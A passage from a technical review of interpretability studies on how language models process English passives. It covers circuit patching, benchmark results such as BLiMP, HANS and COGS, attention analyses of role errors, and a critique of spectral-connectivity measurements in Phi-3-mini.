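faithfulness = (patched score − "blinded" score) / ("examined" score − "blinded" score)

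This measure, like Yao and colleagues' sufficiency score, is the share of the gap between the two prompts that patching closes. The researchers chose the smallest circuit they tried that reached 0.85. The components in the table are attention heads, MLPs, and the model's input and output.

| Model | Pairs solved | Connections in circuit | Share of all connections | Components involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
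| GPT-2 small | 49.5% | 1,342 | 11.6% | 109 of 158 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 16,806 | 7.1% | 508 of 702 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.9% | 4,992 | 10.8% | 156 of 308 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 12,017 | 1.7% | 668 of 1,190 |

Qwen's circuit has more connections than the circuits in GPT-2 and Gemma. Punzo and colleagues describe it as much smaller than the others, which is true only as a share of the model. Each of the four circuits involves at least half of its model's components, but the connections are far from arbitrary. Random sets of the same size recovered almost none of the behaviour, and repeating the search with different examples found largely the same connections.

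The researchers then tested whether the connections were necessary by running the "examined" prompt and replacing some connections' values with those from the "blinded" prompt. Replacing only the top 20 reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056, so the models behaved almost as if they had been given the "blinded" prompt. Among connections ranked 21 to 200, replacing the most damaging group of 20 left faithfulness at 0.58 in Qwen and about 0.7 in the other models.

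The 20 connections are necessary for the behaviour, but the models needed more than a thousand connections to reproduce it. The experiment's design offers a simple explanation for why those 20 matter so much. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and that difference can enter the model only through connections from the input. The connection from the input to the first MLP is one of the strongest in the circuits. Replacing it, along with any other important input connections, has nearly the same effect as replacing the verb in the text.

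The same explanation could apply to the search for backups. After removing the top 20 connections, Punzo and colleagues looked for a backup circuit, but the best one reached a faithfulness of only 0.056. If information about the verb never entered the model, no backup circuit could have used it.

### From the verb to "by" to "the"

MLPs mattered more than attention heads in all four models, as they did in Aljaafari and colleagues' circuits. The first MLP was the most important component in GPT-2 and Llama, and tied for most important in Gemma and Qwen. It had little direct effect on the choice between people and things, which came mostly from later MLPs.

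The verb's input vector contains much of the relevant information. When Punzo and colleagues reduced these vectors to their two main dimensions, before any layer had processed them, verbs that call for people separated clearly from verbs that call for things. The early layers therefore don't have to derive from the sentence that "examined" suggests a person. They seem to prepare information about the verb for later MLPs to turn into a preference.

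Attention heads had a much smaller share of the importance scores than MLPs, but the prediction would fail without them, because an MLP can't move information from "examined" to "the". Punzo and colleagues compared the attention maps of the heads in the top 20 connections and found them very similar for the two prompts in a pair. They conclude that the difference between the prompts lies mainly in what the heads read from the positions they attend to.

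The QK circuit directs the head's attention to the verb in both cases, but the OV circuit copies different information from "examined" than from "blinded". Swapping only the attention weights, as Finlayson and colleagues did for agreement, would not reveal this difference.

This conclusion is based on comparing averaged maps by eye. Averages can hide differences on individual sentences, and small changes in attention can matter if the copied vectors are large. The conclusion also applies only to pairs of passives with the same layout, so it doesn't show that attention stays the same when a sentence changes from active to passive.

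The route from verb to "by" to "the" is clearest in Llama. With layers and heads numbered from zero, head 3 in layer 1 and head 18 in layer 3 attend strongly from "by" to the verb. Head 13 in layer 27 then attends mainly from "the" to "by". The evidence in the other models is weaker:

| Model | Verb to "by" | "By" to "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Clear, in early layers | Clear, in the last layer |
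| Gemma 3 4B | Clear in one head | Weak, in the same head |
| GPT-2 small | Some local attention in early layers | No clear step |
| Qwen 3 4B | Weak, in a few heads in the first layer | No clear step |

Even in Llama, this is unlikely to be the whole route. Layer 27 is the last layer, so only one MLP can process what head 13 moves to "the". If any earlier MLP at "the" favours words for people after "examined", another head must have moved information about the verb to that position in an earlier layer.

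In GPT-2, five of the later heads attend strongly to the start of the text. Punzo and colleagues suggest that the model may combine this with local attention between the verb and "by" to route information. But the vector at the start is identical in both prompts, so it can't carry the difference between them. If these heads carry that difference, they must get it from other words, which receive a smaller share of their attention.

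The template also makes it hard to tell whether any of these heads respond to grammar. The verb always comes right before "by", and "by" right before "the", so previous-token heads could produce both steps. Prompts such as "The victim was examined yesterday by the" would separate the two explanations. A head that follows grammar should still attend from "by" to "examined", while a previous-token head would attend to "yesterday".

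Attention maps can only suggest a route, and testing it would require patching particular positions. Researchers could run the "blinded" prompt, replace the early heads' outputs at "by" with those from the "examined" prompt, and see whether the model's preference for a person rises. They could then repeat this while holding the later head's output at "the" fixed. If the later head relays this information, most of the rise should disappear.

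### What a set of passives can't show

Every prompt in the study is passive, so both prompts in a pair contain "was", a participle and "by". The circuits therefore show how the choice of verb affects the agent the model predicts, but not how the model detects the passive or identifies "by" as introducing an agent.

GPT-2 may well represent the passive voice. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features extracted from language models, lists a feature in the attention output of GPT-2 small's layer 5 with the description "passive voice constructions or phrases indicating passive actions". An AI model wrote that description from examples of text that activate the feature. The feature is a reasonable place to start looking, but its description doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the feature to identify agents.

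A different minimal pair could test this more directly. "The guard was watched by the" should be followed by someone who watches, and "The guard was watching by the" by a place, such as "door". Both prompts have the same layout and use the same verb, but only the first is passive. Patching between them could identify the components that make the model predict an agent after "by". It would also show whether the verb-to-"by" attention persists when "by" introduces a place.

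The prompts also name only one participant. A model can predict "doctor" after "The victim was examined by the" from learned associations about which kinds of people examine others. To answer who examined whom after "The lawyer was examined by the author", it must also link each person to a role.

The study also cannot explain the models' failures, because it left out every failed pair. For each model, Punzo and colleagues searched for circuits using 500 pairs that the model had solved by a margin of more than 0.5, then tested those circuits on the remaining solved pairs. On the failed pairs, the models might have used the same circuit with a weaker result, or a different circuit.

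### Moving the circuits to other passives

The researchers also tested the circuits on passives from BLiMP, such as "Amanda was respected by some", where the next word should name a person. In a second test, they kept their own prompts but replaced the common nouns with names of people, places, organisations and products. Because names don't normally follow "the", the researchers removed it and had the models predict the word after "by". A third test combined both changes. The table gives the circuit's accuracy in percent, followed by the full model's.

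| Test | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP prompts, common nouns | 95 / 85 | 91 / 89 | 70 / 92 | 33 / 84 |
| Original prompts, names | 69 / 100 | 89 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 79 / 100 |
| BLiMP prompts, names | 5 / 86 | 17 / 94 | 47 / 84 | 52 / 94 |

The full models score 100% in the second test because the researchers again kept only the pairs the models solved. Llama's circuit performs best in this test. Since the prediction now comes from "by", information about the verb has one fewer step to travel, and the early heads that attend from "by" to the verb could be enough to carry it.

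The BLiMP results are harder to interpret because the right answer is always a person. A circuit that favoured people after every verb would score 100%, and one that favoured things would score 0%. GPT-2's fall from 95% to 5% could come from a shift in its general preference when the answers changed, rather than from a loss of information about the verb. Punzo and colleagues take the uneven transfer as a sign that they have found part of how these models handle animacy, and that other components handle it in other settings.

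### Heads that affect the choice of active or passive

Animacy can also influence whether a model expects a passive. In *Beyond Binary Animacy*, Li, Cong and Francis (2025) compared passive relative clauses, like "the sandbag that's being punched by the woman", with active ones, like "the sandbag that the woman is punching". They tested all four combinations of animate and inanimate nouns. DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, came closest to human preferences, while GPT-Neo and BERT-base were more rigid.

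The same three researchers then looked inside GPT-2 small in *Mechanistic interpretability of Animacy effects on structure choice in GPT-2*, presented at CoNLL in 2026. Punzo and colleagues report finding attention heads that mediate the effect of animacy on the choice between active and passive, meaning that part of the effect passes through those heads.

The heads that help a model predict a passive may not be the ones that help it predict an agent. After "the sandbag that", a left-to-right model has to weigh the passive continuation "'s being" against an active one before it has read the verb or the agent, so the useful information comes from "sandbag", the future patient. After "The victim was examined by the", the sentence is already passive, and the useful information comes mainly from the verb. A head could carry a noun's animacy forward in the first case and contribute nothing in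 the second.

Ablating heads one at a time can miss some that matter, because another head may take over. Fekete and Bjerva (2024) account for this in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* by measuring each head's Shapley value, the average change in accuracy from adding it to many combinations of other heads. Suppose a model scores 90% with either or both of two heads and 50% with neither. Removing one head from the full model changes nothing, so both look useless. Their Shapley values are 20 percentage points each, the average of the 40 points a head adds if it comes first and the zero it adds if it comes second.

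Fekete and Bjerva estimated these values in BERT and RoBERTa for all 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP, including passives, after training small add-on modules and a classifier to pick the grammatical sentence. Related constructions often depended on similar heads, and removing only the ten heads with the highest values, out of 144, had a large effect on accuracy across many types. This is evidence that some heads matter more than others for particular kinds of grammar, but it doesn't show which information those heads copy in a passive. Both models can also attend from the verb directly to the later agent, so they don't need to relay information through "by".

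## Errors on passives and reversed roles, and whether attention explains them

A language model can fail on a passive in at least four different ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Accepting an ungrammatical passive | Preferring "Most cashiers are flirted" to "Most cashiers are disliked" |
| Misreading who did what | Naming the author as the rescuer in "The author was saved by the lawyer" |
| Drawing a false inference | Concluding from the same sentence that the author saved the lawyer |
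| Failing to produce a passive | Rewriting "The lawyer saved the author" as "The lawyer was saved by the author" |

A model can make one of these errors without the others. It might correctly identify which verbs can be passive but mix up which person acted on the other. It might also represent the roles correctly but still draw a false inference, because it relies on a shortcut that worked well during training.

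### Accepting ungrammatical passives

The BLiMP benchmark includes three sets of 1,000 sentence pairs about passives. *BLiMP* (2019), which introduced it, compares GPT-2 large with people and with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The scores are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

| Acceptable sentence | Word that makes it unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
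|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina's supervisor. | smiled | 71 | 89 | 99 |
| Most cashiers are disliked. | flirted | 70 | 79 | 86 |
| Amanda was respected by some waitresses. | picture | 54 | 77 | 98 |

The pairs with "smiled" and "flirted" test whether a verb can be passive, not who acted. The 5-gram model gets about 70% of them right, so short word sequences partly predict the answer. The pair with "picture" comes closer to testing roles, because only a living thing can respect someone. GPT-2 falls furthest behind people on this type of pair. But, as in Punzo and colleagues' tests, a model could pass just by favoring words for people in general.

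*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for often producing sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. A model's BLiMP scores may therefore not predict how well it handles the passives that people write.

Some verbs take an object but sound odd in the passive, as in "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, asked people to rate 140 pairs of active and passive sentences. They also trained five GPT-2-sized models on 100 million words and measured how much each verb's score dropped in the passive. Across verbs, the drops in the models' scores correlated with the drops in human ratings at 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a model limited to three-word sequences. Across individual sentences,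 the correlation was 0.65, well below the ceiling of 0.93 set by the consistency of the human ratings.

Leong and Linzen then altered the training text and found that the models' judgements depended both on how often a verb appeared in the passive and on whether its objects were things that an action changes. Such errors therefore look more like uncertainty about particular verbs than a failure to understand the passive.

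### Drawing false inferences

The worst failures come from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced a test for this task called HANS. They trained BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and then tested it on passive sentences. BERT accepted nearly every valid inference, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", but also nearly every invalid one, such as from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers".

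These sentences were reversible, but BERT's failure wasn't specific to passives. It also judged that "The senators mentioned the artist" entails "The artist mentioned the senators". McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to predict entailment whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. In MNLI, 2,158 examples support this shortcut and only 261 contradict it. Crowdworkers showed no such bias. Across all of HANS, they correctly judged 75% of valid inferences and 77% of invalid ones.

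Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked whether BERT lacked the grammatical information or just didn't use it for this task. They took sentences from MNLI, paired each with a version that swapped subject and object, and added the pairs to the training data as examples of false inferences. If BERT already had the information, a few examples of one structure should help with others.

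This worked for most structures. With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, accuracy on active swaps rose from 19% to 100%. Accuracy on false inferences from sentences with relative clauses rose from 33% to 77%. Passives were the exception:

| Swapped pairs added | Valid passive inferences accepted | False passive inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 101 | 99% | 4% |
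| 405 | 67% | 29% |
| 1,215 | 67% | 13% |

Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training may not have given it a strong representation of passives. The added pairs are another possible explanation. In all of them, the second sentence reverses the order of the nouns in the first, and the inference is false. A valid inference from a passive to an active also reverses the nouns, while a false one keeps them in order. A model that learned "reversed nouns mean a false inference" would get every passive wrong. With 1,215 added pairs, BERT had moved partly toward this pattern, accepting 87% of the false inferences but only 67% of the valid ones.

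One result counts against this explanation. When Min and colleagues also added passive rewrites, some with the same meaning as the original and some with the roles reversed, BERT still rejected only 1% of false passive inferences. But the passive was the second sentence in those examples and is the first in HANS, so BERT may have learned something that didn't transfer.

BERT also scored very high overall on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data. But when they left out the valid passives and kept the invalid ones, BERT rejected every valid passive in the test, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence means "no". Together, these results show how readily BERT picks up shortcuts from inference examples, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it knows who acted.

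### Reading roles in new passives

Two studies tested roles more directly by checking whether models could apply them to words they had never seen in a passive. Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022), in *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, used verbs like "give". In most passives, the subject is the thing acted on, but in "The dog was given the ball" it is the recipient. A model that applied the usual pattern would misread the dog as the thing given.

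They invented two nouns, "ricket" for recipients and "thax" for gifts, and taught them to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with a few active sentences such as "I gave the ricket a box". Only the vectors for the two new words could change during training. The models then had to place the words in passives such as "A ___ was given the ___". Accuracy was 100%, apart from two DistilBERT scores of 97.5% and 80%.

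BERT's original training had therefore taught it a lot about roles in passives, so missing knowledge is less likely to explain its failure on HANS. But because recipients are usually living and gifts usually aren't, the models could have learned that a ricket is alive and then placed it wherever a living thing fits. Petty and colleagues found that BERT prefers living nouns in recipient positions, in both actives and passives. The experiment also leaves out the giver, so it can't show whether BERT can identify an agent.

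Kim and Linzen (2020) included passives with agents in *COGS*. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate sentences into logical formulas. For "The tool was blessed by the girl", the formula has to mark the girl as the agent of "bless" and the tool as the thing blessed. "Bless" appeared in only one training sentence, which was active. On 1,000 new passives with "bless", the transformers averaged 99% accuracy, with 49 errors in total over five runs. LSTMs, an older type of network, scored 45 to 48%.

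Kim and Linzen offer one possible reason for the high score. Their training data had equal numbers of short and long passives, and the formula for a long passive begins with the formula for the matching short one, so the transformers had plenty of relevant practice with other verbs. The transformers did much worse on unfamiliar structures and averaged only 35% across all the generalisation tests.

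The transformers did worse on the reverse test, scoring 61% on actives after seeing a verb only in a passive. The training sentence might explain the difference, since the example given for this test, "The book was squeezed", names no agent, while "The crocodile blessed William" names both participants. With 100 training sentences per new verb instead of one, the score rose to 89%.

### Producing a passive

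In the COGS test labeled "active to passive", the model reads a passive sentence and writes a formula, so the 99% score doesn't measure how well it produces passives. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, because its grammatical rewrites include turning actives into passives. Some rewrites have two steps. For example, "The baker took the muffin away" becomes "The muffin was taken away by the baker" and then "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?"

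Either step could cause a wrong final question, so counting production errors would require scoring the passive separately. The sentences would also need to be reversible, unlike the muffin example. Few error rates are available for reversible sentences, so this is the least documented of the four errors.

### Where the errors are now

The inference results come from a 2018 model. In the 2026 study by Dawlah and colleagues, the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT correctly answered 99% of questions about roles in sentences that included reversible passives. Recent models of this size no longer seem to treat the first noun of a simple passive as the agent by default. In the study's doctor and lawyer example, however, the model's confidence still fell when the less expected person acted.

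Errors have lasted longer in garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader at first. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", an example quoted by McCoy and colleagues, some people say that Jerry played the violin. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested models with questions about similar sentences, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, was right 78% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since o1-preview came out in 2024.

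Some garden-path sentences contain a passive without "was". In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", someone else hired the chef, but a reader may at first take the chef to be doing the hiring. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) covers this and six other difficult structures. The order of difficulty among the structures was closer to people's for larger models. People do better on the easier versions of the sentences, but models did so only if they were neither too weak nor too strong, presumably because the strongest models can handle both versions.

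Neither of these studies tests reversible passives with "was" and "by". Published error rates for the leading commercial models on such sentences are hard to find, so any claim that current models "fail on passives" should specify the model and the kind of error.

### Role errors and attention in the same sentences

Lee and colleagues measured both role errors and attention, which makes their study the most relevant to whether one causes the other. They used sentences from earlier studies of people's brain responses, in three conditions:

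| Condition | Pairs | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped nouns | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
| Changed verb form | 96 | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |
| Replaced noun | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |

For seven versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, they calculated the surprisal of each verb, which is higher when the model finds the verb less likely:

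surprisal = −log₂ p(verb | context)

surprisal effect = surprisal in the implausible sentence − surprisal in the plausible one

An effect of 3 bits would mean that the model gave the verb 8 (2³) times as much probability in the plausible sentence as in the implausible one. An effect of zero would mean that it gave the verb the same probability in both.

People's early brain responses distinguish plausible from implausible verbs when a noun has been replaced, but not when the nouns have been swapped or the verb form has been changed. The models also showed a larger effect for replaced nouns than for swapped ones, and GPT-2 small showed no sensitivity to swaps. But in every model, changing the verb form had by far the largest effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues from specific words, while people use a more general representation of roles.

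The changed-verb condition is the only one with passives, but a model could show the large effect there without understanding them. Meals don't devour anything, so the sentences aren't reversible, and the model only has to assign "devoured" a higher probability than "devouring" after "The hearty meal was".

Lee and colleagues next trained linear probes to tell plausible verbs from implausible ones at each layer of four models. For "devoured" against "devouring", the probes were nearly perfect in every model, but they could have succeeded just by detecting the verb ending, since the plausible verb was a past participle and the implausible one ended in "-ing". In the other two conditions, which used the same verb in both sentences, probes stayed close to chance on GPT-2 small, reached about 70% on GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and reached 80 to 90% on RoBERTa-large. For swapped nouns, the RoBERTa-large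 probes fell from 90% to 70% in the final layers, so some of the information may be lost before it can affect the output.

In the third experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether the models performed poorly on swapped nouns because they had confused the subject with the object. In GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-large, they found the head with the most attention from the verb to its subject and measured that head's attention to each noun. Each cell shows the plausible sentence first and the implausible one second.

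| Model and condition | Verb to subject | Verb to object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, swapped | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, replaced | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| RoBERTa-large, swapped | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| RoBERTa-large, replaced | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.06 / 0.04 |

Even in GPT-2 small, the head gave the subject almost three times as much weight as the object, whether or not the sentence made sense. Lee and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that the model had mixed up the roles. They suggest it may correctly represent that the customer served the waitress but fail to use this when estimating the probability of "served". Word associations aren't enough for that estimate, because "waitress", "customer" and "served" fit together well in either order.

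This is a reasonable interpretation, but the attention results support it only weakly. The researchers chose each head because it attends to subjects, so it was already likely to favour them. The subject in these sentences is also one or two words before the verb, so a head that attends by position could produce similar numbers. The attention weights also don't show whether the head copied any information about the waitress's role.

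The model also needs information about the object to judge whether the verb fits, and a different head could fail to deliver it. Lee and colleagues describe their method of choosing heads as correlational and suggest causal experiments. They didn't measure attention in the changed-verb condition, so the study has no attention results for passives.

### Rival explanations

If a model names the wrong agent in a passive, several explanations are possible, and they predict different patterns of error:

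| Explanation | Predicted errors |
|---|---|
| Word order: the model takes the first noun as the agent | Reversible passives, including short ones, but not simple actives |
| Plausibility: the model picks the more typical agent | Actives and passives alike, whenever the less typical person acts |
| Rarity: the model saw too few passives in training | Passives whichever noun is the agent, with fewer errors after training on more passives |
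| Copying: the model repeats a word that followed similar words earlier | Errors that change with the wording of the question and the words before each noun |
| Misrouting: attention brings information from the wrong position | Errors that disappear when researchers correct the attention weights |

Word order could explain BERT's results after training on swapped pairs, and this explanation fits Denning and colleagues' finding that sentence vectors group more by structure than by roles. But it can't explain the doctor and lawyer example, where the model ranked the right person first in both passives.

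Plausibility explains that example better, although the sentence structure also seemed to affect the model's confidence. Lee and colleagues describe a similar result from Kauf and colleagues (2023), who found that models could tell sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" from their reverse, but only when one participant was living and the other wasn't.

Passives make up only about one in ten utterances, according to a study cited by Leong and Linzen. Their experiments show that frequency affects which passives a model accepts, but they do not show that it affects how a model assigns roles. The COGS result is consistent with rarity causing the errors, because passives were common in the training data and the transformers interpreted them well. A better test would be to train several models on text that differs only in its share of passives, and compare their errors on reversible sentences.

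Copying could matter most when a question repeats words from the sentence. A test with questions only about agents could hide this effect, as the earlier table of copying and roles showed.

These explanations can overlap with misrouting. A model that takes the first noun as the agent still needs attention heads to carry information about that noun to later tokens. Those heads may be working as they did on millions of active sentences, where the first noun usually was the agent. Calling the error a failure of attention would explain little unless attention differs between the passives the model gets wrong and those it gets right.

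### An experiment that could show misrouting

To test for misrouting, researchers need sentences that the model gets wrong and closely matched ones that it gets right. Suppose a left-to-right model names the wrong rescuer after "The author was saved by the lawyer" but names the right helper after "The author was helped by the lawyer". The tokens line up, and the same person acts in both. The experiment could then go as follows:

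1. Collect many such pairs, with each noun as the agent in half of them, and ask about both the agent and the patient.
2. In the solved sentences, use activation patching to find the heads that carry information about who acted.
3. Run the failed sentences again, giving those heads the attention weights they had in the matching solved sentences. Leave the rest of the model to run as usual.
4. Do the reverse, giving the heads in solved sentences the weights from failed ones.

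If attention weights from solved cases correct the answers and weights from failed cases introduce the errors, then where the heads attend is a cause of the errors. Changing the same number of other heads should have little effect. The correction should also work for questions about the patient. Otherwise, the new weights might simply make "lawyer" more likely, which would correct the answer about the agent even if the model still confused the roles.

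If changing the weights does nothing, the next step is to patch the vectors that the heads copy and repeat the check on both questions. An improvement would mean that the heads attend to the right words but copy the wrong information. If the heads already copy the right information in the failed sentences, the problem must come later, as Lee and colleagues propose for swapped nouns.

Comparing passives with actives can't replace this experiment, because attention could change with the sentence structure even when the model interprets the sentence correctly. For example, researchers have reported a loss of early-layer connectivity in the Phi-3 model on English passives, but this loss alone doesn't show that the model misinterprets them. Even if correcting a head's attention fixes the answer, the original fault may lie in an earlier layer, because the head computes its attention weights from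 the outputs of earlier components. Researchers could check this by patching the inputs to the head's queries and keys and seeing whether that corrects its attention.

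## The reported loss of early-layer connectivity on English passives

*Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) makes the most direct claim that early attention heads fail on passives. The claim concerns Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter left-to-right model that Microsoft released in April 2024. In the model's early layers, a measure of how well attention links the tokens of a sentence drops by up to 91% when an English sentence is passive. Noël attributes the drop to a few heads in layer 2, calls them induction heads, and partly reverses the drop by adding a vector to the residual stream. But none of the experiments tests whether the model can identify who did what, so the drop could occur without the model misreading the sentence.

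### Turning attention into a graph

A graph is a set of points joined by links, and each link can have a weight. Noël treats every token as a point and uses attention weights as the links. "Saved" may attend to "author" more than "author" attends to "saved", so the method averages the two directions, and then averages over the heads in a layer:

W = Σₕ αₕ (Aₕ + Aₕᵀ) / 2

Here Aₕ is the table of attention weights for head h, and the head weights αₕ sum to 1. The graph's Laplacian is

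L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds each token's degree, the total weight of its links. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) builds the same graph and spells out what the Laplacian measures. Give each token i a number xᵢ. Then

xᵀLx = Σ W(i, j) (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over pairs of tokens

The quantity xᵀLx is small when strongly linked tokens have similar numbers xᵢ. Algebraic connectivity, or the Fiedler value, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. It equals the smallest possible value of xᵀLx / Σxᵢ² when the numbers sum to zero and aren't all zero.

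If the graph has two separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, so the connectivity is 0. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives the theorem that connectivity is above zero only if the links connect the whole graph. A value near zero means that some group of tokens has only weak links to the rest.

Connectivity can be high even if attention doesn't track grammar. If every token attends only to the first one, the graph is a star whose links all have the same weight, w. When one outer token is assigned the number 1, another −1, and all the others 0, two links contribute w each and the squares sum to 2, so the ratio is 2w / 2 = w. No other choice gives a lower ratio, so the connectivity is w. In a left-to-right model, w is 0.5 because the method averages a weight of 1 in one direction with 0 in the other.

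If each of eight tokens attends only to the one before it, the graph is a chain with a connectivity of 1 − cos(π/8), or about 0.08. By this measure, a layer that attends only to the first token is more than six times as well connected as a layer of perfect previous-token heads, which induction heads normally depend on.

### The drop in Phi-3-mini

On active English sentences, Noël reports a connectivity of about 0.90 at layer 2. On passives, the values are much lower in the early layers and then recover:

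| Layer | Connectivity on passives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.56 |
| 7 and later | 0.69–0.88 |

In Phi-3-mini, English connectivity averaged over layers 2 to 5 is 0.62 lower for passives than for actives. In Phi-3.5-mini, the next version, it is 0.64 lower. None of the other nine languages changes by more than 0.06 in Phi-3-mini, although Arabic falls by 0.13 in Phi-3.5-mini. English connectivity falls by at most 0.04 in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and rises by 0.01 in Phi-4.

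Noël attributes this pattern to the models' training. Earlier Phi models learned mainly from code and textbook-style text, much of it synthetic. On this account, the move to chat data in Phi-3 left English processing dependent on a few fragile heads, and Phi-4 no longer has the problem. Noël acknowledges that a proper test would train identical models on different data.

The size of the drop varies widely. Noël (2025), in *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*, had already studied the same layers of Phi-3-mini in 20 languages. Connectivity in English fell by 0.446, or by 0.444 in a larger test with 50 paraphrases in each voice. In a robustness check in the 2026 paper, plain passives that began like "The book was written by" showed a drop of only 0.18, less than a quarter of the 0.76 reported for layer 2. Long noun phrases reduced the drop to 0.13, and a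 relative clause before the verb increased it to 0.24. Connectivity fell in all these tests, but the results don't support a single figure of about 90%.

Much of the drop also occurs in two constructions that can be active. Noël reports connectivity of about 0.29 for sentences with dative shift ("gave the author a book") or a fronted adverbial ("Yesterday the lawyer called"). If the baseline is still 0.90, that is a drop of 0.61, or 80% of the drop for passives at layer 2. Connectivity instead rises by 0.06 for questions with words like "who" or "what". Phi-3-mini's early attention therefore seems to respond to several changes in sentence form.

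### How well the sentences match

The 2026 paper illustrates its sentence pairs with "The author translated the account" and "The account had been evaluated by the electrician." The verb, the tense and one of the participants differ, so this isn't a minimal pair. The passive also has three more words, even though Noël describes the pairs as controlled for length in tokens. An active sentence such as "The electrician had been evaluating the old account" would match the passive better. The main text gives the number of pairs per language as 200, but an appendix gives it as 20.

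Length affects many measures of this kind. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) used related measures to detect false statements by language models. Controlling for text length lowered the detection scores by up to 0.28, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the result in Phi-3-mini, because French and German passives are also usually longer than the matching actives, yet connectivity barely changed in either language in the 2026 study. But length could still combine with something specific to English, such as how the tokeniser splits particular words. The "watched" and "watching" prompts from the section on information flow would be a stricter test, since they have the same layout and only one is passive.

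### Why 0.90 doesn't fit the published formula

In a left-to-right model, no other token can attend to the last one. The last token's weights on earlier tokens sum to at most 1, and averaging the two directions halves them, so its degree is at most one half. Its attention to itself cancels in L because it adds the same amount to D and W.

This puts a ceiling on the connectivity of the whole sentence. Give the last token the number 1 and each of the other n − 1 tokens the number −1/(n − 1). The ratio xᵀLx / Σxᵢ² then equals the last token's degree times n/(n − 1), so

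connectivity ≤ n / (2(n − 1))

The limit is about 0.57 for eight tokens. No attention pattern can produce a value of 0.90 on an input with more than two tokens.

The 2025 paper offers a likely explanation. Its default was the random-walk Laplacian,

L_rw = I − D⁻¹W

which divides each token's links by that token's degree. A last token with few links then no longer holds the value below 0.57, and a star graph has a connectivity of exactly 1.

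*Spectral Trust Framework*, the page for Noël's software, also points to normalisation. It gives typical connectivity values of about 1.0 with self-attention included and about 2.0 without it. Under the unnormalised formula, L = D − W, removing self-attention would not change connectivity. The 2026 paper gives that formula twice, but its values probably come from a normalised one.

The choice affects the interpretation, because self-attention counts in the random-walk version. Suppose every token after the first gives a share s of its attention to itself and the rest to the first token. The random-walk connectivity is then

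(1 − s) / (1 + s)

With s at 5%, this is 0.90. With s at 75%, it is 0.14. These happen to be the two values that Noël reports for layer 2, although the attention patterns here are invented. The table compares four such patterns for an eight-token sentence:

| Where tokens attend | L = D − W | Random-walk version |
|---|---|---|
| All to the first token | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5% to themselves, 95% to the first token | 0.48 | 0.90 |
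| 75% to themselves, 25% to the first token | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| All to the previous token | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A single token, such as the full stop that often ends a sentence, could cause most of the drop. If the last token of a ten-token sentence gives 75% of its attention to itself, its links to other tokens have a total weight of 0.125, and its degree, including self-attention, is 0.875. The random-walk connectivity of the sentence is then at most 0.125 / (0.875 × 0.9125), or 0.16, even if all other tokens attend exactly as they do in active sentences.

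Noël did find that leaving out the final punctuation could raise connectivity in pilot tests of Phi-4 on Japanese written in Latin letters.

The reported entropy of attention at layer 2 of Phi-3-mini falls from 1.134 on actives to 0.247 on passives, so attention is much more concentrated when the model processes passives. This is consistent with more self-attention, more attention to the previous token, or both. A map of which tokens receive the weight would help distinguish these possibilities, as would recalculating connectivity without the last token.

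Another problem is that two of the robustness checks in Noël's 2025 paper show small differences where there should be none. One replaces the random-walk Laplacian with a symmetric version, which always has the same eigenvalues. The other compares weighting heads by their total attention with weighting them equally. These are equivalent because every token's attention sums to 1, so each head's total is the number of tokens. Yet the average change for Phi-3-mini is −0.112 by default, −0.105 with the symmetric version and −0.109 with equal weights. Either the code departs from the formulas or the comparisons used different data.

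### Low connectivity without a known reading problem

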